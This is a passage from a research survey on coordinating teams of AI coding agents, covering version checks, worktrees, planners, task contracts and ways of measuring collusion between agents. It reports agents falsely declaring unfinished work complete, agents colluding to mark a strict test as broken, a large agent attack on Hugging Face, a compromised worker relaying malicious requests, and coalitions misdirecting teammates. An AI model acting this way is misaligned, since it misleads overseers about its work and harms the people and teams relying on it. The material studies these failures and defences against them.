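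All these checks depend on knowing what an agent has read. According to Lyu and colleagues, S-Bus infers this from agents' web traffic, and it missed 74% of the reads on one set of coding tasks. A check that runs only when agents write can also miss an agent that only reads. In 3 of 100 sessions in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, one agent read a support ticket and passed on its decision, and then another agent changed the ticket. The first agent had saved nothing, so there was no write to reject. In the card payments example, a version check would catch the change from seconds to milliseconds only if the second worker had opened the file that defines the function. Even then, the worker would have to notice that the new unit affects its own code.

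### Data that merges automatically

Some kinds of data can combine changes without locks or rejections. Suppose one agent adds the label "urgent" to an entry in a task list while another adds "tax" to the same entry. The system can keep both labels, and the result is the same whichever change arrives first. Computer scientists call data with this property a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. grite stores its task records this way, while a tracker that saves each record as a whole file would lose one of the labels. But if both agents change the entry's title, only one title can remain, so grite keeps the later one and the other disappears from the entry.

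Code is a harder case. A CRDT can ensure that every character two agents type ends up in the file, but Cho and Lee (2026) explain in *AgentRoom* that two incompatible versions of a function can both survive the merge and break the program. Their system, AgentRoom, therefore supplements automatic merging by letting agents claim files, post messages and see which files others have claimed. It refuses a second claim on the same file.

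Cho and Lee gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents ten minutes to build the server software for a financial ledger, a job involving at least 15 files. Another copy of the model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate workspaces, files combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents with automatic merging | 0.575 | 11 |
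| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with tools for claims, messages and status | 0.669 | 14 |

Automatic merging alone did little better than a single agent, and the largest gain came with the tools for claims and status. Cho and Lee conclude that coordination matters more than merging, but they say so cautiously because the conclusion rests on few runs and the confidence interval includes zero. The data support the ranking of the arrangements but not an estimate of how much each part contributed.

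The difference between the full system and separate workspaces is much clearer, but it is less impressive than it looks because the separate workspaces allowed lost updates. When both agents had written a file with the same name, the later file replaced the other. A Git merge would have reported the conflict.

AgentRoom's most reliable benefit was fewer runs in which agents gave up after writing almost nothing. Across several models and tasks, this happened in 40 of 131 runs with one agent and 5 of 94 runs with two agents in AgentRoom. Part of that improvement may come simply from having a second agent when the first gives up. The average score on the ledger fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

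A small comparison suggests that the system, and not just the agents, should track which agent has claimed which file. In two runs, agents claimed files through ordinary chat messages. In one of these, both agents announced their claims at the same time, neither noticed the clash, and the result passed no tests. All seven runs with the claim tool succeeded.

### Separate worktrees and a planned merge

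A Git worktree is a separate working folder for the same repository, usually on its own branch (a separate line of changes). An agent can edit and test code there without affecting the others until somebody merges its work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) combines worktrees with a planner. The planner works out how the parts of the program depend on each other and assigns a part only when everything it needs is already in the main version. Closely connected files go to the same worker. Each worker runs the relevant tests before submitting its changes. If the changes conflict with the main version, the worker fetches the latest code, resolves the conflict and resubmits.

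The method beat a single agent with all three models that Geng and Neubig tested. Their headline gains of 14.7 percentage points on writing Python libraries and 25.6 on reproducing research papers both come from MiniMax 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each. Doubling a single agent's step limit brought little or no improvement, so a larger budget alone probably doesn't explain the result. But on the Python libraries, the Sonnet team took more than twice as long as a single agent and cost about four times as much, partly because the agents worked in parallel but their changes were merged and tested one at a time.

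To test whether the worktrees mattered, Geng and Neubig also put all the workers in one folder and told them to stay out of each other's files. With Sonnet 4.5, this team scored 56.1% on the Python libraries, compared with 59.1% for the team with worktrees. On the research papers it scored 55.5%, below both the worktree team (63.3%) and a single agent (57.2%). Unlike the libraries, the papers had no clear file structure to divide, so the instruction to stay out of each other's files was harder to follow.

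Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result when they used the same worktree method as a baseline for STORM. On the Python libraries, worktrees did worse than a single agent with all three models, by 2.6 points with Sonnet 4.6, about 18 with Qwen and about 21 with DeepSeek. On the research papers, worktrees did better than a single agent with Sonnet and Qwen, but not with DeepSeek. The single agent on Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than Geng and Neubig's on Sonnet 4.5, which left less room for improvement. Liu and colleagues were also testing a rival system, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The evidence so far that worktrees improve on a single agent is mixed, and it is clearest where the single agent does badly.

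Version checks may also work better than worktrees as workers are added. Geng and Neubig's results with worktrees on the libraries improved from two workers to four but got worse with eight, while STORM, which uses version checks, raised its average with Sonnet 4.6 from 71.3% with two workers to 87.1% with a maximum of eight. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents in worktrees can make incompatible decisions for a long time before anyone finds out, whereas a version check exposes the problem while the agent is still working on that part of the code.

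A worktree also protects only what is in the repository. Agents that change a live database or a Kubernetes cluster are still working on the same system, which usually can't be copied and merged like code.

People who run several coding agents at once handle conflicting changes in different ways. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users at their own research organisation. Eleven divided the code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's work. One used worktrees and branches, while another kept to one branch at a time because several were too confusing. Two kept agents on entirely separate projects, and one accepted overlaps and resolved the conflicts later. One participant had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

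### How often agents' changes conflict in real repositories

*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary projects. It presents MergeGym, a benchmark built from public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Among 577,045 pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time, only 7.4% changed any of the same files. A third of those overlaps involved only documentation, settings and similar files.

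Conflicts are much more common when agents do change the same code. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the merge for 5,936 pairs of accepted pull requests that shared a source file, and 21.1% had a textual conflict. The rate ranged from 5% for pairs that shared one source file to 24% for pairs that shared six or more. These figures exclude rejected pull requests and semantic conflicts.

In a separate sample of 716 pairs of changes, 19.8% of pairs from the same coding agent conflicted, compared with 41.7% of pairs from different agents, such as one change by OpenAI's Codex and another by Claude Code. Subramanian and colleagues don't conclude from this that agents from different companies work badly together, because they deliberately included many more mixed pairs than occur in practice, and the two groups came from different mixes of projects and agents. When they compared one pair of each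 kind within each of 60 repositories, the rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Some coding agents also produce more conflicts than others even among their own changes. Given this, the researchers would expect 37.4% of the mixed pairs to conflict, not far below the 41.7% observed.

In this sample, 47.3% of the conflicts were between pull requests that listed no changed files in common. Suppose the refund worker starts a branch on Monday and edits the tax file. On Tuesday, somebody else changes the tax file in the main version. The discount worker starts a branch from the new main version on Wednesday and edits only the checkout file. The two workers' branches can then conflict in the tax file, because the discount worker's branch includes Tuesday's change. Subramanian and colleagues were able to rebuild 48 of 79 such pairs from a common starting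 point, and none of those 48 still conflicted. In some cases, the real conflict may have been between an old branch and the main version, but the data could not show how often.

Comparing lists of changed files is therefore a poor way to predict conflicts. Trying the merge is better. It usually takes a fraction of a second, so Subramanian and colleagues recommend doing it for every pair. But the change that makes card payments retry after 0.03 seconds would still merge cleanly, and catching it would take a test that measures the wait.

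Teams can also avoid overlaps by delaying some of the work. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this using the history of 97 repositories. Handling one pull request at a time removed every overlap in files but increased the total time by a median of 167%. Delaying only the changes that a statistical model expected to overlap removed about 92% of the overlaps in a typical repository and added 65% to the time. With perfect predictions, this approach would have removed every overlap and added 33% to the time. A planner that can foresee overlaps when it divides the work could therefore save a good deal of waiting.

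## Hierarchies and narrow task contracts

In a hierarchy, one agent assigns work to the others. This agent can prevent many conflicts before anyone writes code, because it looks at the whole task and gives each part to one worker. How well this works depends on the plan and on the instructions each worker receives.

### How a planner divides the work

A planner reads the request and any existing code, breaks the job into parts and works out which parts depend on others. Parts that don't depend on others can start immediately. For the rest, the planner can either wait for the parts they need or decide in advance what those parts will look like, so that workers can build on them before they exist. Each worker receives a description of its own part and returns its changes with a short report. The planner then updates the plan and assigns more work.

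The planner also has to choose where to divide the job. The invoicing team's planner divided it by feature, but it could have divided it by layer, with one worker for the database, another for the calculations and a third for the web pages. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents built ten web applications from scratch under ten forms of organisation, and an automated grader scored the results out of 100. On a program for managing a company's equipment, teams divided by feature scored 82.4 and those divided by layer scored 57.2. A single action in that program has to update the database, keep each business's records separate and add an entry to a log, and no worker in a layered team is responsible for all of it. Over all ten projects, the gap in final scores was only about five points.

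### Cursor's experiments with hundreds of agents

Cursor has tried several ways of organising very large teams of agents. Its main test was writing a web browser from scratch, which Wilson Lin began as a side project. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of the work and often declared success when it was far from finished.

The first team described in Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) had no hierarchy. The agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and report progress. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task. But agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or edited the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

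Cursor then replaced the lock with version checks, which were simpler and more robust. But the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. None took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work, and the team worked for long periods without making progress.

The next design gave agents different roles. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer follow-up by Lin, describes a planner that set out the approach and the expected results, and an executor, the lead agent, that carried out the plan by giving tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the project needed another round. The design solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held everyone up, and agents heading in the wrong direction often couldn't correct course until the next round.

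Cursor therefore removed the judge and let the executor do the planning as well. The executor now had to plan, assign tasks, check on workers, review code, merge it and decide when the project was complete. It paused at random, stopped running workers, wrote code itself and said the work was finished when it wasn't. Lin attributes these failures to the executor having too many jobs at once.

In the design that followed, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give a self-contained part to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a hand-off describing what it did and any concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the instructions. The planner can therefore learn of problems with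 its plan without following every step of the work.

Cursor also removed the integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts before merging, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be free of errors, because one typo could halt the team while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin suggests accepting a small, steady number of errors and repairing them on a separate branch before release. The system reached about 1,000 commits an hour and wrote over a million lines of code in about a week.

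In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin compared the old and new versions of a redesigned system by having each reimplement SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Across four combinations of models, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite after four hours, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

A hierarchy can still fail, as the old version did. With Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker, it had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it at just under two hours, while the new version had fewer than a thousand in four hours. Planners that didn't know about each other had built the same things separately, and the program ended up with three SQL packages. In the new version, planners make design decisions themselves, record them in shared documents and must not let two branches of the hierarchy decide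 the same question. In January, Lin held that workers could resolve merge conflicts themselves, but by July Lin considered them bad at it because they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves the conflicts.

These posts are a company's account of its own product, and none of them reports a controlled comparison of a hierarchy with a team of equals. Cursor changed the models and instructions as well as the structure during the browser project, so the results can't be attributed to the hierarchy alone. The SQLite test kept the models and the time limit the same, but it compared two hierarchies, and the new one also had a different version control system, additional reviewers and new instructions. The accounts of what failed are more useful than the headline numbers, since a company has little reason to invent failures.

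### Error amplification in different team structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the controlled comparison that Cursor's posts lack. Its latest version covers 260 configurations, which combine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five structures. One structure is a single agent. In an independent team, agents work without communicating and a final step combines their results. In a centralised team, a planner assigns the work and combines the results. In a decentralised team, agents communicate directly with each other. A hybrid team has both a planner and direct communication. The researchers kept the task instructions, tools and total computing budget the same for all five.

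Kim and Liu (2026) define error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. Their article, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarises an earlier version of the paper by Kim and colleagues. Errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner, which can catch a worker's error before combining the results.

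*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of how this could work. Suppose three workers do separate parts of a job, each makes a serious mistake 10% of the time, and any such mistake spoils the result. Without checking, the team fails about 27% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one worker. If a planner catches three-quarters of the mistakes, the team fails about 7% of the time. Catching about three-quarters of mistakes would also account for the fall from 17.2 to 4.4.

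However, the factor of 17.2 is better evidence that unchecked errors spread than of how often a team's final answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues describe the errors as "trace-level", and a trace is the record of an agent's steps. The factor can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents, because if a single agent fails 10% of the time, a team can fail at most ten times as often.

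The effect on results depended on the task. On financial analysis, where different agents can examine revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralised teams did 9.2% better. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse, and independent teams did worst. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that required many tools, such as office work with 16 tools, because each agent had only part of the computing budget and used some of it for coordination.

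Kim and colleagues found that extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. On two coding benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of configurations. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a later version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not a universal principle. That caution seems right, because although the full statistical model picks the best structure in 87% of unseen cases, it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, compared with 51% in the earlier version, which had 180 configurations and four benchmarks.

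These results are compatible with Cursor's. Kim and colleagues gave a team no more computing power than a single agent, while Cursor wanted to know whether ten times the computing power could produce ten times the useful work. A browser also has many parts that agents can build at the same time. A company willing to pay more to finish sooner may want a large team even where a single agent would use the budget more efficiently.

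Ren and colleagues conclude from their ten web applications that heavy management makes results worse, but their figures are mixed. The table compares average final scores for teams with a managing agent, teams whose members claimed their own tasks, and pipelines in which an architect, programmers and a tester worked almost entirely in sequence.

| Model | Managing agent | Agents claim tasks | Pipeline |
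|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 78.3 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 |

The manager helped Flash, the lowest-scoring of the three models, and slightly hurt the others. For most projects the researchers ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

### What a task contract contains

A task contract puts the planner's instructions in a form that a worker can follow and somebody else can check. It should cover the goal, the inputs the worker may rely on, the changes it may make, the interface (how its code connects with other workers' code), the check that decides whether the work is finished, and the circumstances in which it must stop and ask. The invoicing team's planner could have given the refund worker this contract:

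| Field | Contract for the refund worker |
|---|---|
| Goal | Let the shop refund some or all of the items on a paid invoice, and never return more than the customer paid. |
| Inputs | Version 212 of the program, the owner's requirements for refunds, and the discount worker's contract. |
| Permitted changes | Edit the refund files and add tests for them. Read anything. Do not edit the pricing or checkout files, and do not change or disable existing tests. |
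| Interface | Get the amount from `amount_paid`, which the discount worker is writing. It takes one line of an invoice and returns what the customer paid for it after discounts, in cents. |
| Check | All existing tests pass. A $100 coat sold at 20% off produces a refund of $80, and the program rejects a second refund for the same coat. |
| Stop and ask | Ask the planner if the work requires a change to another file, or if the requirements don't settle a question, such as which exchange rate applies to a refund in euros. |

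The interface field would have prevented the original mistake with the $100 refund, and the check would have caught it if it had happened anyway. The refund worker can test its code with a temporary version of `amount_paid` that always returns 8,000 cents, but the reviewer has to repeat the test after merging the real one.

The last field matters because language models often guess where a person would ask. A worker is less likely to choose an exchange rate without mentioning it if it has permission to ask and an example of when to do so.

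Ren and colleagues offer some evidence for writing the check early. In one of their arrangements, some agents turned the requirements into tests before the others began coding. After the first round of work, these teams averaged 54 points over the three models in the table above, compared with an average of 39 across all ten arrangements. The pipeline averaged 52, so teams can also start well without early tests.

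Lin also reports that prohibitions such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish, and that asking a planner for 20 to 100 tasks produced far more ambitious plans than asking for "many". But a long checklist can lead an agent to neglect anything not on it, so a contract should explain the goal as well as list requirements.

A precise contract can also let a cheaper model do the work. In the SQLite test, the workers cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 filled every role, but $411 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's Composer 2.5 did the coding. Both teams eventually passed all the tests. When Claude Fable 5 planned instead of Opus, planning cost slightly less, but the Composer workers used several times as many tokens and the whole run cost more.

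### Approving changes before agents make them

A contract that only asks a worker to leave other files alone depends on the worker obeying it. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) presents a system that enforces the limits. Before starting, each worker declares which version of the code it is using, what it will change, what it might need to change, what it depends on and which tests its work should pass. A program then uses fixed rules to compare the declaration with those of the other active workers, so no language model decides who may edit what.

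If the declarations don't overlap, the workers can proceed in parallel. If two workers need different parts of the same file, Claim Plane can restrict each to its own lines. If their changes would conflict, it makes them take turns. It sends back declarations that are unclear or that depend on each other in a circle. Workers make their edits through a separate program, which blocks any change that Claim Plane has not approved. The guarantee doesn't cover edits made outside that program.

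Planners can rarely foresee every file a worker will need. If the refund worker reserves everything it might touch, others wait unnecessarily, but if it reserves too little, it can't finish. Under Claim Plane, a worker therefore reserves only what it will definitely change, such as the refund file, and declares what it might change, such as the invoice template. When the refund worker tries to edit the template, Claim Plane approves the edit only if no other worker has reserved the same lines. It also refuses edits that the worker never declared.

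Nikolaev tried the system on six pairs of features from CooperBench:

| Arrangement | Pairs that passed | Pairs that had to take turns from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work without Claim Plane | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Claim Plane, reserving all possible changes at the start | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Claim Plane, reserving possible changes when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| Always taking turns | 4 of 6 | 6 |

Claim Plane approved seven additional changes during the work and blocked two that workers had not declared. The mechanism worked as designed, but the test doesn't show that it produces better code. The perfect score came from an arrangement that removed all parallel work. Simply taking turns produced four successes, which suggests how much chance can affect a test of this size. The agents also received hints from the benchmark's reference solutions about where to look in the code. Nikolaev explicitly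 claims no advantage and plans a larger test with 30 pairs.

### Checking code against recorded commitments

Reserving a file settles who may edit it but not what the new code will do. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing free-form messages between agents with structured records. Some records contain findings about the code, which the harness shows to other workers when they open the relevant part. Others are contracts for the interfaces between workers.

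In the invoicing program, the discount worker would record that `amount_paid` takes one line of an invoice and returns a whole number. The harness creates a stub, an empty placeholder with the right name and inputs, so that the refund worker can start writing code that uses it. When the discount worker submits the real function, a program checks the code without running it and rejects it if it clearly contradicts the contract, such as by requiring two inputs. If the discount worker later revises the contract, the harness notifies the refund worker. The refund worker can't complete its task until it has read the new version and confirmed what it depends on.

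Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks that require agents to build a whole program from a description. On average, AECP teams passed 52.1% of the tests and single agents passed 47.1%. AECP teams scored 28.2% higher, in relative terms, than teams that used ordinary messages, and 8.5% higher than teams in which a manager merged work from separate worktrees. The comparison with ordinary messages is the most informative, because both kinds of team had the same plan, number of workers and shared workspace. But it doesn't separate the benefit of contracts from that of shared findings.

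AECP used 46% more tokens than a single agent, and with a strong model the gain could be negligible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 alone and 0.70 with AECP on one benchmark, and 0.65 alone and 0.68 with AECP on another. In a single run with Opus 4.6, one agent did best on small programs and AECP did best on large ones. When Xue and colleagues let the planner choose the team size for each of 104 tasks, it assigned one worker to 39 of them. The average time was 18.6% lower than when it always used three workers, and the score was the same.

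The contracts found real mismatches. With Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, the checker rejected at least one submission in 54% of tasks. But it can detect only differences in form. A version of `amount_paid` that returned the $100 list price instead of the $80 the customer paid would still pass, because both are whole numbers of cents. Only a test of the program's behaviour, such as the one in the refund worker's contract, would expose that error.

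Removing free-form messages also closed one route for harmful instructions. In 20 test cases, Xue and colleagues compromised one worker and told it to pass a malicious request to its teammates. The request reached another worker in 19 cases with ordinary messages and in none with AECP. They did not test requests hidden in the structured records or in shared code, so the results don't show that AECP is secure in general.

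### What a hierarchy costs

A mistake in the plan can reach every worker. Suppose the planner misreads the owner's requirements and writes in both the discount and refund contracts that refunds use the list price. The two workers' code fits together and passes every test in the contracts, but the shop again refunds $100 for an $80 coat. The planner is unlikely to catch the mistake in review because it would rely on the same misreading. Somebody has to compare the finished program with the owner's original requirements.

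Cursor's browser project had this problem on a much larger scale. The first version's design could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial specification. Agents with vague instructions to implement web standards also spent their time on obscure features. A single agent can misunderstand its instructions too, but hundreds of workers will build far more on a misunderstanding before anyone notices.

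Planners can also cause failures by putting work in the wrong order. In the web applications that Ren and colleagues tested, a broken dependency, such as the login page, caused 11% of the failed checks. One such fault blocked 14 later checks in a single run, even though some of the code they were meant to test may have been correct. A planner can reduce this risk by having workers finish and test the parts that others depend on before assigning the rest.

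The planner may also become a bottleneck, as Cursor's overloaded executor and integrator did. AECP took 24.9% less time on average than the teams with a central manager that merged everyone's work. A managing agent can also add cost without improving the result. With GLM-5.2, a team with a managing agent spent about $72 per project and a team divided by feature spent $45, for nearly identical final scores. With the two DeepSeek models, the costs were about the same. Subplanners reduce the root planner's load, but they bring back the original coordination problem among the planners. Cursor's planners, for example, built the same component separately.

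Finally, contracts go out of date. In 62% of tasks in the AECP runs with Opus 4.6, at least one interface changed in a way that affected another worker. For example, if the discount worker discovers that some discounts apply to a whole invoice, `amount_paid` can no longer work from a single line. A strict contract would leave the refund worker building on a function that doesn't work, so the planner has to revise both contracts and tell both workers.

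Cursor's solution is to let a worker change core code outside its assigned area if it considers the change worthwhile, and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and update their own work. This works only if the change causes a compile error. If `amount_paid` keeps its name and inputs but starts to include tax, everything still compiles, and the refund worker may never see the comment.

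## Collusion between agents: how it is defined, measured and discouraged

A task contract specifies what a worker must deliver, but workers may also cooperate on something nobody assigned. The refund worker and the currency worker did this when they agreed to mark a strict test as broken. Workers who collude in this way form a coalition.

Coalitions can also be very large. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR. Measuring how often ordinary teams collude takes experiments with a control group, because one incident can't show the rate.

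### Measuring collusion by its cost to the team

Members of a team should coordinate, so an agreement between two of them isn't evidence of collusion by itself. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, therefore define collusion by its effect on the team's goal. A coalition colludes if its choices lower the team's score by at least a chosen amount, Δ:

score without collusion − score with collusion ≥ Δ

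In theory, the baseline without collusion is the best score the team could achieve. Language models often miss the best solution even when they cooperate, so in practice the baseline is the score of the same kind of team working under normal conditions.

The definition needs a task with an explicit score. Nakamura and colleagues use distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each agent controls some of the choices and commits to them once, after exchanging messages with the others. In one setting, agents represent software engineers and each picks a ticket (a small piece of work) from a list. The score rises with the number and priority of the tickets they cover, and falls when a ticket suits an engineer's skills badly or when two agents pick the same one. Because each agent commits only once, a researcher can change one agent's choice and recalculate the score without running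 the agents again.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier and more general formal definition of collusion. It covers partially observable stochastic games, in which agents act repeatedly and each sees only part of the situation. The paper also gives theoretical and experimental results for three ways of changing a game to reduce collusion. Real projects are more like these games than like a single round of choices. But Nakamura and colleagues chose the single round because in a long game it is harder to separate what a coalition did from what the situation allowed. Their method leaves out memory, delayed effects and long sequences of decisions.

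A member of a coalition can also pursue both goals at once. Nakamura and colleagues describe this with a weight, λ, and treat the agent as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × the team's score + λ × the coalition's score

At λ = 0 the agent works only for the team, and at λ = 1 only for the coalition. The auditor uses λ to describe the agents' behaviour, and the agents don't calculate it. Collusion is "unprompted" if an agent's instructions correspond to a λ of 0 but its behaviour looks like a λ above 0.

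### Regret and coalition advantage

A coalition can benefit without lowering the team's score much, so it also helps to compare members with non-members. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have received, with the other agents' choices unchanged, minus the reward it received. Coalition advantage is the mean regret of the non-members minus the mean regret of the members.

Suppose the invoicing team now has five workers, and each picks one job from a long list. The refund worker and the currency worker agree privately to steer the others away from the most valuable jobs.

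| Worker | Points received | Best available, given the others' choices | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund (member) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Currency (member) | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Discount | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Tax | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Reports | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The members' mean regret is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and the non-members' is (4 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 3. The coalition advantage is therefore 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points. The team received 28 points in total. If it would have received 36 without the private agreement, the agreement also reduced the team's total by 8 points.

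Coalition advantage can miss a coalition that takes the best jobs first, because the calculation holds everyone else's choices fixed. If nothing better is left for the other workers, their regret is zero, however bad their jobs are. An advantage can also arise by luck, so a single positive value is weak evidence of collusion without a control.

The auditor must also know which agents are in the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues assume that this is known, which is reasonable in an experiment that created the coalition. In a real team of ten agents, there are 1,012 possible coalitions of two to nine agents, and some will have a large advantage by chance.

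### A private channel between two ordinary agents

The best-known result from COLOSSEUM concerns agents that were not told to collude. In the control condition, all the agents in a team shared one public channel. In the test condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel that only they could read. Their instructions were the same as in the control and did not hint at collusion. Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models, each on the same ten versions of the problem with and without the private channel. In a further condition, they told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward.

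They measured actions by coalition advantage and talk by a score from 0 to 5, which another language model assigned after reading the messages.

| Change from the control | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose by any amount | 11 of 19 models (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Score for collusive talk rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

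The two rows use different thresholds. Any increase in advantage counts, however small, while talk has to become clearly more collusive. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to have a higher or lower advantage than its control, 11 or more of the 19 would have a higher one about a third of the time. The rows are therefore weak evidence that most models collude when they have the chance and keep quiet about it, though the paper's main text suggests this when it says that ordinary instructions produce more "hidden" collusion.

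The significance tests in the paper's appendix support the same conclusion. With ordinary instructions, the private channel raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small decrease. The score for collusive talk clearly rose, by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The appendix describes unprompted collusion as mainly attempts made in talk, which fits the data better than the main text's emphasis on hidden collusion.

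Half a point is also a small change on a scale where 1 means very weak hints and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The paper's example of an unprompted message is something a good teammate would write. In it, an agent claims a high-priority job that suits its skills, suggests a cheaper job for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 versions of the problem. In this test the private channel did raise coalition advantage, by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But they chose this model because its advantage had been high in the first ten versions, and they describe the result as exploratory. A new test of several models, each on 50 versions, would be more convincing.

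Even a reliable effect could come from either secrecy or more opportunities to communicate. The private channel gave the pair both, and two agents that exchange more messages may coordinate better without any wish to exclude the others. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't fully separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to give a control pair the same extra channel but let everyone read it. For now, there is good evidence that a private channel makes agents' talk somewhat more suspicious, but little evidence that it generally changes what they do.

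### Why auditors need both messages and actions

Even when the agents had instructions to collude, their talk didn't reliably match their actions. Across the nineteen models, the correlation between the change in talk and the change in advantage was weakly negative and not statistically significant. Slides by Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues in *Cooperative AI seminar*, which predate the paper's revision, give examples in which the judge missed collusion that appeared in the regret measures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, or found collusion that the actions didn't support, with two Kimi K2 models.

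An agent can plan to collude and fail. To check whether the Kimi agents had failed because they acted after others had taken the good tickets, the researchers let the coalition choose first. This did not significantly improve its results, which suggests that better choices were available and the agents didn't take them. An auditor who looked only at results would miss such an attempt, even though a more capable model might succeed with the same plan.

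Messages alone are just as unreliable a sign of collusion. Two agents may say little and still make choices that favour each other, or their conversation may sound like ordinary planning. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did. But it can assess only what the agents wrote.

Actions that look collusive but aren't accompanied by suspicious messages also call for caution, because they can occur by chance. A sensible auditor would rerun the task with the private channel closed if the agents had an unexplained advantage, and would check what they did after any suspicious conversation.

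### Members that control what others need

A coalition's membership can matter more than its goal. Nakamura and colleagues tested this in a simulated hospital system, where departments schedule patients and a provisioner distributes scarce supplies. They gave coalitions one of three goals: to benefit themselves while leaving the overall result unchanged, to benefit themselves regardless of the overall result, or to damage the overall result even if that also harmed themselves. The regret figures below run from 0 for the best possible result to 1 for the worst.

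Coalitions that included the provisioner usually got what they wanted. When they tried to benefit themselves, their own regret was 0.02 to 0.08, and overall regret was 0.04 to 0.09, which matched that of honest teams. When they tried to do damage, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions made up only of departments had fewer ways to influence the outcome. When they covertly tried to benefit themselves, their own regret was 0.20 to 0.32. When they tried to do damage, overall regret rose to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models, but only to 0.07 with Kimi K2. Each condition had just five random starting points, but the difference in the members' own regret is large.

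The hospital's total score would not have revealed the self-serving coalitions that included a provisioner. The reviewer has the corresponding role in the invoicing team, because every change goes through the reviewer. An agreement between the reviewer and one worker deserves more attention than an agreement between two workers, because it could let that worker's changes through without proper tests while the number of finished features looked normal.

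A coalition without such control has to influence the other agents instead. In the ticket setting, Nakamura and colleagues told colluding agents to misdirect others by presenting bad choices as helpful, to claim authority, or to offer favours in return for concessions. They tried each tactic with three models and three communication networks, and report that misdirection worked most consistently. Their detailed figures only partly support this. Misdirection and claims of authority each lowered the coalition's regret in five of the nine combinations, but misdirection was safer. At worst it raised the members' regret by about 40%, while claims of authority and offers of favours sometimes more than doubled it because the colluding agents ended up choosing the same ticket.

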